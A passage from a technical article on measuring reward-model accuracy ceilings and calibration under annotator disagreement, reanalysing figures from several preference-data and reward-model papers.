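A 5–0 vote gives 1, a 4–1 vote gives 0.6 and a 3–2 vote gives 0.4. The average of these values over comparisons estimates A for any panel size of two or more. Summing the squared vote shares instead gives 0.68 for a 4–1 vote and 0.52 for a 3–2 vote, because it also counts each annotator's agreement with themselves.

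The evaluator can put A into the bounds, then narrow the range by splitting the panel, using some votes to predict the winner and the rest to test the prediction. A few votes can pick the wrong side, so this method tends to understate the ceiling. Ishida and colleagues show that knowing the true majority side would remove this bias. Even without that knowledge, the result is usually a better lower bound than A.

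Using a calibrated reward model's predictions in place of q requires no extra labels, but Ushio and colleagues warn that even perfectly calibrated values can give a badly wrong estimate of the ceiling. A calibrated model's average confidence only gives that model's own accuracy. In world 3, for example, a model that always predicts 0.7 is calibrated and would give a ceiling of 0.70, although the true ceiling is 1. Ushio and colleagues also prove that a recalibration method called isotonic regression gives the right answer with enough data, provided the original values rank the items correctly by q, which is a strong assumption for a reward model.

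The repeated labels also have to come from the same process as the test labels. Ushio and colleagues describe an image classifier whose error was lower than the estimated minimum. The repeated labels came from people who saw shrunken photographs, while the original labels were assigned before the photographs were shrunk, so the repeated labels contained more disagreement. The same could happen with preference data if the annotators who supplied the repeated labels had less time or vaguer instructions. If a model beats its ceiling by more than sampling noise can explain, another possible reason is that it trained on the test data.

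### Two ceilings for a panel of five designers

Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, asked professional designers to compare images from four generators on nine criteria, such as typography and color harmony. A panel of five designers judged each comparison. The vote was 5–0 in 17.3% of comparisons, 4–1 in 36.1% and 3–2 in 46.6%.

The paper gives two ceilings for a model trained on these votes. The first is the average majority share, 0.741, which the paper describes as one designer's accuracy against the majority of the other four. But the formula includes the designer's own vote when determining the majority. In a 3–2 comparison, the other four split 2–2 if the designer voted with the majority, and 3–1 against the designer otherwise. If ties count as half, a designer matches the other four in 30% of these comparisons, not the 60% the formula uses. The corrected average is 0.173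 + 0.8 × 0.361 + 0.3 × 0.466 = 0.602.

We get the second ceiling, 0.767, by assuming that the best model is always right on 5–0 and 4–1 votes and right half the time on 3–2 votes.

Five coin-tossing designers would have an average majority share of 0.6875, so 0.741 is closer to chance than it looks. (Zhu and colleagues give 0.625 as the average for random raters, but the probabilities in their own appendix average to 0.6875.) The unbiased formula gives

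A = 0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.6 + 0.466 × 0.4 = 0.576

so the ceiling against one random designer's choice is between 0.576 and 0.695. Both published figures are above this range.

The full vote counts narrow the range further. Two imaginary populations reproduce all three vote shares:

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 53% evenly split, the rest 79/21 | 4% unanimous, the rest 67/33 |
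| Ceiling against one designer | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Ceiling against the majority of five | 0.70 | 0.81 |

These are the most extreme cases, so every other population that fits the vote shares has ceilings between those in the table, apart from sampling error. The calculation treats the five designers as random draws from a larger pool. If the pool were only these five people and their choices never changed, q would equal the vote share and 0.741 would be the correct ceiling for single labels.

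Zhu and colleagues trained a small model on the votes and report an accuracy of 0.611, which they describe as 13 points below the ceiling. They treat this as accuracy at predicting the panel's most common choice, so the last row of the table applies, and the true distance is between 9 and 20 points. Both published ceilings fall inside that row's range, but neither is a strict limit. They call any accuracy above 0.78 suspect, yet a model could legitimately reach 0.81 in population 2. A good model can also do better than chance on 3–2 votes. If 67% of designers prefer A, A also wins about 67% of the 3–2 votes. Their model got 60% of the 3–2 votes right.

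### An estimate that ranged from 38% to 103%

With about three votes per item, the choice of estimator can determine the conclusion. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) estimates how much of a classifier's error on emotion labels is unavoidable. Its main dataset averages 3.4 annotators per text. The classifier's error was 38.8% when the labels were grouped into seven categories.

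Raw vote shares put the lowest possible error at 25.8%, while an estimator that corrects for the small number of votes put it at 39.1%. If the first figure is right, the classifier could still improve a lot, but if the second is right, it has already beaten the best possible model.

Inoshita also measured the lowest possible error as a share of the classifier's actual error, using some annotators to estimate the lowest possible error and others to score the classifier. This *irreducible share* was about 0.52 with raw vote shares, 0.38 with raw vote shares after removing an estimate of careless answers, and between 0.90 and 1.03 with estimators that correct for few votes. A share above 1 is impossible, so Inoshita treats it as a sign of a problem with the estimate or the data. The only conclusion that held in every check was that at least about 33% of the error is irreducible.

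The problem is worse with more than two categories than it would be for preferences, but estimates also ranged widely on two-option tasks with about five annotators. The estimated irreducible share ran from 0.41 to 0.64 for offensiveness and from 0.36 to 0.67 for irony.

Part of the range comes from a choice about whose answers the predicted probability should match. If it should match those of the whole annotator pool, careless answers are part of q, and removing them makes the ceiling too high. If it should match only what careful annotators would choose, the evaluator has to remove the careless answers, which requires assumptions about how careless people answer.

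### The ceiling moves when the target is a majority

Because a vote usually hides the minority, a model can match majority labels more often than single labels. How far the ceiling rises depends on how the disagreement is distributed:

| | One label | Majority of 5 | Very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1: q is 0.9 or 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| World 2: q is always 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 1 |
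| World 3: q is 1 or 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An accuracy of 0.80 would be impossible against single labels in world 2, apart from luck, but unremarkable against majorities of 25.

Comparisons between models and people often mix these targets. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people graded 168 images, and any two of them gave the same grade 57.6% of the time on average. An AI judge matched the majority grade 67.9% of the time, but it had almost no advantage when compared with individual annotators. Its κ with each of the four ranged from 0.53 to 0.58, while the average κ between two people was 0.53.

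*UrbanAlign* (2026) avoids comparing a single person with a majority, but still mistakes the agreement rate for the ceiling on accuracy. It uses votes on pairs of images, for example on which looks safer. The researchers randomly split the voters on each pair into two groups, and the groups' majorities agreed on safety 81.6% of the time. Their model's accuracy was 81.8%, so they suggest that the safety category is fully solved. But a group's majority is also a noisy label, so the same bounds apply. With 81.6% agreement, the best possible accuracy against one group's majority is between 82% and 90%. The model's accuracy in the other five categories was lower, between 68.5% and 74.2%, so it clearly had room to improve there.

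Majority labels also make individual experts look worse than they are. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues point out in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) that if 60% of experts support the majority answer, another expert from the same population should match it only 60% of the time. They tested this on chest X-rays by comparing three radiologists' labels with the majority label from five others. The three matched the majority 95% of the time when the five were unanimous and 63% of the time when the five split 3–2.

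AI models compared best with radiologists on the contested X-rays. One comparison covered the detection of medical devices such as tubes, using a score that penalizes both missed findings and false alarms. On unanimous cases, the radiologists scored 0.98, and the two models compared with them scored more than 0.22 lower. On cases with a 3–2 split, the radiologists scored 0.72, while the four models tested averaged 0.76. An overall score would have hidden the models' failures on the clear cases, so Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by level of agreement. This is equally sensible for reward models.

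### Agreement figures from preference datasets

The bounds let us reinterpret agreement rates that papers published without a ceiling. Shen and colleagues quote the first two rates below from early work on RLHF. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a chatbot predecessor, on human preferences.

| Data | Agreement | Ceiling against one label | Brier floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | 0.76 | 0.76 to 0.86 | 0.12 |
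| Instructions (InstructGPT) | 0.73 | 0.73 to 0.84 | 0.135 |
| Research reports | 0.714 | 0.71 to 0.83 | 0.14 |
| Generated videos | 0.594 | 0.59 to 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Graphic design | 0.576 | 0.63 to 0.69 | 0.21 |

A reward model with 75% accuracy on the InstructGPT comparisons would exceed the agreement rate but could still be nine points below the ceiling. The same accuracy on the video comparisons would be implausibly high. The first row is less certain than the others because Shen and colleagues describe the 76% as human agreement with the collected preferences, which may not mean agreement between two annotators from the same pool.

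The video figure comes from *IsoVRBench* (2026), which also shows how much agreement depends on which comparisons are used. Pairwise agreement was 59.4% on 240 ordinary comparisons of generated videos. On pairs where the researchers had altered the videos, people scored between 84% and 100%, depending on the alteration. For two alterations that reused frames, people scored 93% and 100%, while the median reward model scored 39.8% and 47.7%. Low agreement on ordinary videos would not justify those errors. An evaluator needs the agreement rate for the comparisons in the test set, not one from a similar task.

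Bai and colleagues report a figure that doesn't fit the formula. They measured how often crowdworkers, Anthropic's researchers and their largest reward model made the same choices on about 320 comparisons. The researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time. The reward model agreed most with the crowdworkers, as expected from its training, but it also agreed with the researchers slightly more than the crowdworkers did.

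The formula for the upper bound needs two annotators from the same pool. Suppose the crowdworkers are unanimous in every comparison and the researchers are too, but the two groups prefer opposite responses in 37% of comparisons. Agreement between the groups is then 63%, but a model could match the crowdworkers' labels every time. The 63% is still a lower bound on the ceiling for crowdworkers' labels, because a researcher's choice is one possible prediction of a crowdworker's choice.

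The model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, but it didn't need better judgment to do so. If most people in both groups prefer the same responses, a model that always sides with the majority will agree with the researchers at least as often as a crowdworker does. The difference could also be due to chance, since the standard error of an agreement rate of 63% on 320 comparisons is almost three percentage points. Bai and colleagues suspected the sample was unrepresentative, because the reward model's accuracy was several points lower on it than on the full test set.

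### When could a model be more accurate than people?

If there is a correct answer, a model that beats human agreement might also be right more often than people are. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proposes a test for this that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Two annotators who are both right must agree. If one annotator being right doesn't make another less likely to be right, the average annotator's accuracy can't exceed √A, where A is the rate at which two annotators agree. With A = 0.73, the average annotator is right at most about 85% of the time.

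Next, the test compares the model with an aggregated human label, usually the majority. Xu and colleagues prove that the model's rate of agreement with that label is a lower bound on its true accuracy, provided that when the label is wrong, the model is more likely to be correct than to repeat the mistake. If the model's lower bound is above the upper bound for people, the model is more accurate than the average annotator. By this standard, several models that classify sentiment or judge whether one sentence follows from another had already surpassed the average annotator.

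A model can pass this test on single labels only by luck, because √A is always at least as high as the highest possible accuracy ceiling. With A = 0.73, the model's accuracy would have to exceed 0.854, but the ceiling is at most 0.839. The evaluator needs several votes per comparison to build the majority label.

The assumption about the majority's mistakes is also hard to defend for reward models, because they learn from the same kind of people who produce the majority label. If most annotators prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, the model will probably learn to score it higher too. Bai and colleagues found an example in a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Their reward model scored the intended response higher 86% of the time, above a human average of 75% from another study. But in each of its three most confident mistakes, it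 scored a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance.

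## Judge a published calibration figure

Papers tend to report calibration as a single ECE value or diagram and leave the details to the methods section or an appendix. Six questions cover most of what can go wrong.

| Question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| What does the label record? | One person's choice tests p as an agreement rate. A majority vote or a checked answer tests something else. |
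| Who gave it? | q belongs to a particular pool of people. Labels from a language model need not match it. |
| Which comparisons did the researchers drop? | Without ties and weak preferences, people look more united than they are. |
| How did they orient the pairs and turn scores into probabilities? | Putting the chosen response first, or rescaling the scores, can produce an ECE that has nothing to do with calibration. |
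| How many comparisons and bins went into each number? | They set the noise floor. |
| Did several people label any of the same comparisons? | If not, the item-level error is unknown. |

### A well-calibrated curve from 2022

Bai and colleagues published a calibration curve instead of an ECE. They grouped test comparisons by the gap between the reward model's two scores and plotted how often the crowdworker preferred the response the reward model scored higher. They also plotted 1/(1 + exp(−gap)), the curve a calibrated model should follow. Models trained only on helpfulness data followed it very closely, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident.

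Each label was one crowdworker's choice, which is the right kind of label for testing an agreement rate. The test set was also large. The researchers held out 35% of roughly 140,000 comparisons so that they could measure calibration more precisely. Divided into 20 equal-count bins, 49,000 comparisons would give a standard error of about one percentage point per bin. (The real error is somewhat larger, because a typical conversation contributed about four comparisons.)

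However, when the researchers reviewed their crowdworkers, they found that about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data. The curve therefore mostly describes how well the models predicted a small group whose choices they had also trained on.

The researchers also removed close calls. Crowdworkers could rate how strong their preference was, and the dataset includes only comparisons rated above the weakest option. Suppose a model predicts a 0.70 chance that people will choose the response it scores higher, and they do so in 700 of 1,000 comparisons. Suppose also that 300 of these comparisons get the weakest rating, and that people choose the higher-scored response in 165 of them. Removing those 300 leaves 700 comparisons, and people choose the higher-scored response in 535 of them, or 76%. The model was perfectly calibrated on all 1,000 comparisons but now looks underconfident by six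 percentage points.

This happens if the model learned from all the comparisons and the close calls were removed only from the test set. Bai and colleagues filtered the whole dataset, so their models should have learned to predict 0.76 for such a group and would look calibrated on the filtered test set. They also filtered the helpfulness data, where the models weren't underconfident. The filter is therefore a poor explanation for the mixed models' slight underconfidence.

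The filter matters more to anyone who uses the model afterwards, because real users also face close calls. Across all 1,000 comparisons, a model that had learned to predict 0.76 would be six points overconfident. The curve supports only the claim that when a crowdworker from this pool had more than a faint preference, the helpfulness models gave that preference about the right probability.

Bai and colleagues wanted to use the scores as rewards, and argued that a given reward should then correspond to a predictable preference rate. They limited this claim to scores within the range of the curve, and reported significant failures at much higher scores. They also found that accuracy drops when both responses score highly. A calibrated model could show the same drop, because two high-scoring responses usually have similar scores, and a calibrated model is wrong more often when the gap is small.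 A developer would want a separate calibration curve for those pairs, because training pushes the chatbot towards high-scoring responses.

### Noisier training, lower ECE

Shen and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models wrote both the responses and the rankings. The model's ECE was 0.183 on RewardBench, a benchmark of paired good and bad responses. When they trained on data with 30% of the labels swapped, the ECE fell to 0.086.

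Damaging the training data seems like an odd way to improve a model. But a model trained with the log loss learns the frequency of the labels it sees, and random swaps pull that frequency towards one half. If the original labels favor A with frequency q, the new ones favor A with frequency

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

A response that always won before now wins 70% of the time, so a model that fits these labels is unlikely to predict more than 0.70. The order of the responses stays the same, because a larger q still gives a larger result.

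Here is an invented example in which each model has the same confidence in every comparison:

| Model | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 30% of labels swapped | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Original labels, temperature of 2.4 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.18 |

The swaps turned a badly overconfident model into a mildly underconfident one, and the ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Temperature scaling would have calibrated the model better, without the loss of accuracy. If the researchers had swapped half of the labels, the model would have learned to predict 0.50 everywhere, with an ECE of zero.

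The result shows that the model trained on the original labels was overconfident on RewardBench. Moving predictions towards 0.5 while accuracy stays about the same lowers the ECE only if many of the predictions were too extreme.

The noise helped on RewardBench because it offset overconfidence on an unfamiliar test, but it could worsen calibration on other data. Suppose the original model was calibrated on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons. Where their labels favor A 95% of the time, the model trained on swapped labels would predict 0.68 and be much worse calibrated.

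Shen and colleagues recommend that anyone who releases a preference dataset report the calibration error of a reward model trained on it. That is reasonable as long as nobody ranks datasets by this number alone, since a dataset could rank higher just by having more random labels.

### An ECE of 0.48 at 70% accuracy

*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares ordinary training of a whole reward model to ensembles of five LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to one shared model. In one version, a term in the training loss pushes the adapters to differ from each other.

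| Base model | Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Whole model | 0.694 | 0.485 |
| OPT | Ensemble | 0.697 | 0.480 |
| OPT | Diverse ensemble | 0.697 | 0.481 |
| Llama 2 | Whole model | 0.685 | 0.515 |
| Llama 2 | Ensemble | 0.710 | 0.496 |
| Llama 2 | Diverse ensemble | 0.720 | 0.485 |

These ECEs are far too high for the accuracies reported with them. Confidence lies between 0.5 and 1. If a model with 70% accuracy is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is its average confidence minus 0.70, which is at most 0.30. If it's underconfident in every bin, its ECE is at most 0.20. An ECE of 0.48 would require the model to be more accurate when it is unsure than when it is certain.

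The paper's definition of the ECE explains part of this. It uses the predicted probability of the *chosen* response as the confidence, counts a comparison as correct if the chosen response has the higher score, and sorts comparisons into 15 bins by reward difference. Suppose the model's actual confidence, meaning the probability it gives to the response it scores higher, is c. If the annotator chose that response, the paper's accuracy is 1 and its confidence is c. If the annotator chose the other response, the accuracy is 0 and the confidence is 1 − c. The gap is 1 − c in both cases, so as long as no bin mixes positive and negative reward differences, the ECE is one minus the average of c, however often the model is right.

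That makes the ECE meaningless as a measure of calibration, but it doesn't fully explain the numbers. An ECE of 0.48 would mean an average confidence of about 0.52. Zhai and colleagues rescaled the reward differences so that the largest one in the test set is 4.6, which corresponds to a probability of 0.99. A probability of 0.52 corresponds to a difference of 0.08, so the largest difference would have to be almost 60 times a typical one. A single outlier could produce that ratio, but it's hard to believe this happened for several models. An ECE of 0.515 is impossible under this definition, because no comparison can contribute more than 0.5, however the comparisons are binned.

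A sign error in the printed probability formula may explain the table. The formula's last line is 1/(1 + exp(r_chosen − r_rejected)), which lacks the minus sign before the difference and so gives the higher-scoring response the lower probability. If the code had the same error, each distance would be c instead of 1 − c, and most bins would contribute more than 0.5. In a bin around zero, wins and losses would largely cancel. For example, if three quarters of the comparisons had an average confidence of 0.64 and the rest fell in a middle bin with a gap of 0.05, the ECE would be 0.49, in line with the table.

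But the mistake may exist only on paper. The training loss in the same paper also lacks its minus sign, and a model really trained that way would have learned to prefer the rejected responses. Without the code, nobody can tell. (Binning by the size of the difference, regardless of its sign, wouldn't rescue the figures. At 70% accuracy it would normally give at most 0.20 with the correct formula and about 0.40 with the reversed one.)

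Oddly, accuracy and ECE in the table also add up to about 1.18 for every OPT model and to between 1.20 and 1.21 for every Llama model. With six models this could be a coincidence, but the ECE seems to give almost no information beyond the accuracy.

Even with the sign and orientation corrected, the rescaling would make the ECE unusable. If the largest gap is 12, every gap shrinks by a factor of 2.6, and a prediction of 0.70 becomes 0.58. The largest gap therefore affects the confidence of every prediction in the test set, and it differs between models. The OPT results are further limited because Zhai and colleagues relabelled that dataset with another reward model, so its labels aren't human choices. The Llama models trained on human choices from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness data.

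The accuracies are usable, but the ECEs are not. The paper's main proposal is to penalize rewards on which the ensemble members disagree. The evidence for this proposal comes from separate reinforcement learning experiments, so the problem with the ECE doesn't refute it.

### Below 0.1, with a noise floor of 0.03 or 0.04

*RewardUQ* compares four methods that estimate the uncertainty of each reward, and reports that ECE on RewardBench typically stays below 0.1. The researchers count each comparison in both orders and don't rescale the scores to the test set, so the problems in the previous case don't arise.

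To judge the figure, we need the noise floor. RewardBench has 2,985 comparisons, but *RewardUQ* computes the ECE separately in four categories and then averages the results. The floor therefore depends on the sizes of the categories. For a perfectly calibrated model that is right about 80% of the time, with equal-count bins of confidence, the usual formula gives:

| Category | Comparisons | Floor with 5 bins | Floor with 10 bins |
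|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 0.038 | 0.053 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 0.033 | 0.047 |
| Safety | 740 | 0.026 | 0.037 |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | 0.019 | 0.027 |
| Average of the four | | 0.029 | 0.041 |
| All comparisons together | 2,985 | 0.013 | 0.018 |

Ten bins between 0 and 1 amount to five bins of confidence. For models that are right only 65% of the time, the floors are about a fifth higher. *RewardUQ* also leaves out very long examples and gives some subcategories extra weight, both of which raise the floors slightly.

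Averaging ECE over the four categories more than doubles the floor, but it prevents errors in different categories from canceling. In a pooled ECE, a model's overconfidence about safety can cancel its underconfidence about chat.

An average ECE of 0.09 would be well above the floor and would mean real miscalibration, but a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of 0.04. Since "below 0.1" covers both cases, it supports the claim that these models weren't wildly miscalibrated on RewardBench, but not a ranking of methods whose ECEs differ by only 0.01 or 0.02.

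Noise also affected how the researchers chose their training settings. They required an ECE of at most 0.05 on about 1,000 held-out UltraFeedback comparisons. With ten confidence bins and rates near 0.65, the floor for a test set of that size is 0.038, and a perfectly calibrated model would fail the requirement about one time in ten. Taking the threshold from a simulation would avoid discarding good settings by chance.

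*RewardUQ* reports an even lower error, typically below 0.04, for the *bounds* on its predictions. Each model gives a lower and an upper bound for p, and the error measures only how far the observed share in a bin falls outside the bound. A model that always gives bounds of 0 and 1 has zero error, so the error is informative only alongside the width of the bounds.

### Benchmarks with a right answer

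The larger issue with RewardBench is that its labels record an intended answer. RewardBench uses pairs in which one response is better for a reason that someone can check, such as a bug or a false statement in the other response. RewardBench 2 mostly asks a model to find the one correct response among four. A calibration test on either benchmark measures whether the model's confidence matches its chance of finding the intended answer. This applies to the RewardBench figures from Shen and colleagues and from *RewardUQ*.

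A reward model that perfectly describes divided users fails this test, as the oracle does on ChaosNLI. If 70% of users would pick the intended response in every pair, a model that always predicts 0.70 has an ECE of 0.30. Tuning the model to lower that figure would make it overconfident about users.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports one of the lowest figures on RewardBench, an ECE of 5.18%. Its reward model gives each response a probability for every whole-number score from 1 to 9. One version is also trained on labels that mark responses as bad (1 to 3), normal (4 to 6) or good (7 to 9).

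| Model, 32 billion parameters | Accuracy in the calibration test | ECE | Accuracy on RewardBench pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 69.56% | 26.72% | |
| Trained on preferences | 81.04% | 10.62% | 91.3% |
| Trained on preferences and quality levels | 90.90% | 5.18% | 88.9% |

The two accuracy columns don't match and rank the trained models in opposite orders, so the calibration test must measure something other than picking the better response of a pair. The paper describes grouping the scores into the three quality levels and comparing them with labels that GPT-4o and people had verified. So 5.18% appears to be the error in a statement such as "this response is good with probability 0.9". The model in the last row had trained on these same levels, which gave it an advantage over the others. The figure is encouraging for a developer who wants to filter out bad responses,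 but it isn't evidence about how often people would choose A over B.

An evaluator could also test the same model on preferences. The model's probability that A wins is the chance that a score drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B, but whole-number scores can tie. If both responses have a 50% chance of a 7 and a 50% chance of an 8, A wins 25% of the time, B wins 25% of the time, and they tie 50% of the time. An evaluator who used 25% as p would conclude that the model favors B. Counting each tie as half a win gives the sensible answer, 0.50.

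Thies and colleagues measured the calibration of reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Each question has four scored responses. They calculated the probability that each response is best by dividing its e^r, where r is its score, by the sum of e^r over all four. Scores of 2.10, 1.25, 0.50 and 0 give the top response a 0.57 probability of being best, although it would have a 0.70 probability of beating the runner-up alone. They left out the Ties category because it doesn't fit this format.

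Thies and colleagues prove that a reward model can be calibrated about which response is best without being calibrated about pairs, and vice versa. In a variation on one of their examples, a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, A, C, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each response is the favorite of a third of the people, so a model that scores all three equally is perfectly calibrated about the favorite. But two thirds of people prefer A to B, and the model predicts 0.50.

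Their chart shows the ten best-calibrated models. The lowest of many noisy estimates are usually low partly by luck, so these models would probably have somewhat higher ECEs on a fresh set of questions. The chart is a reasonable guide to which reward models' confidence matches how often they pick the right answer. To learn which of them predict divided opinions well, someone would have to ask several people about the same responses.

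### A report that answers the questions

A tester can answer all six questions in less than a page. In this example, every number is invented.

> Our p is the probability that one random English-speaking crowdworker from our screened pool finds response A more helpful, with no ties allowed. The test set has 8,000 comparisons from 8,000 prompts, none of which appear in the training data. We assigned the comparisons at random to 412 crowdworkers and dropped none after labelling. We computed p from the model's original scores and sorted the comparisons by confidence into ten equal-count bins. The model's accuracy was 0.68 and its average confidence was 0.73, so it is overconfident. The ECE was 0.052. In simulations of a perfectly calibrated model with the same predictions, the ECE averaged 0.012 and exceeded 0.017 one time in twenty. The Brier score was 0.211. Two more crowdworkers independently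 labelled each of 1,000 randomly selected comparisons. Pairs of labellers agreed 64% of the time. We estimate an item-level error of 0.031 (95% interval: 0.021 to 0.041), which corresponds to a typical miss of about 18 percentage points. We fitted a temperature of 1.3 on 2,000 other prompts. It lowered the ECE to 0.014, close to the noise floor, but lowered the item-level error only to 0.028. Most of the remaining error is grouping loss, which rescaling the scores can't remove. Nobody judged the same comparison twice, so we don't know how much of the disagreement reflects lasting differences between people. We did not check whether the preferred responses were factually correct.
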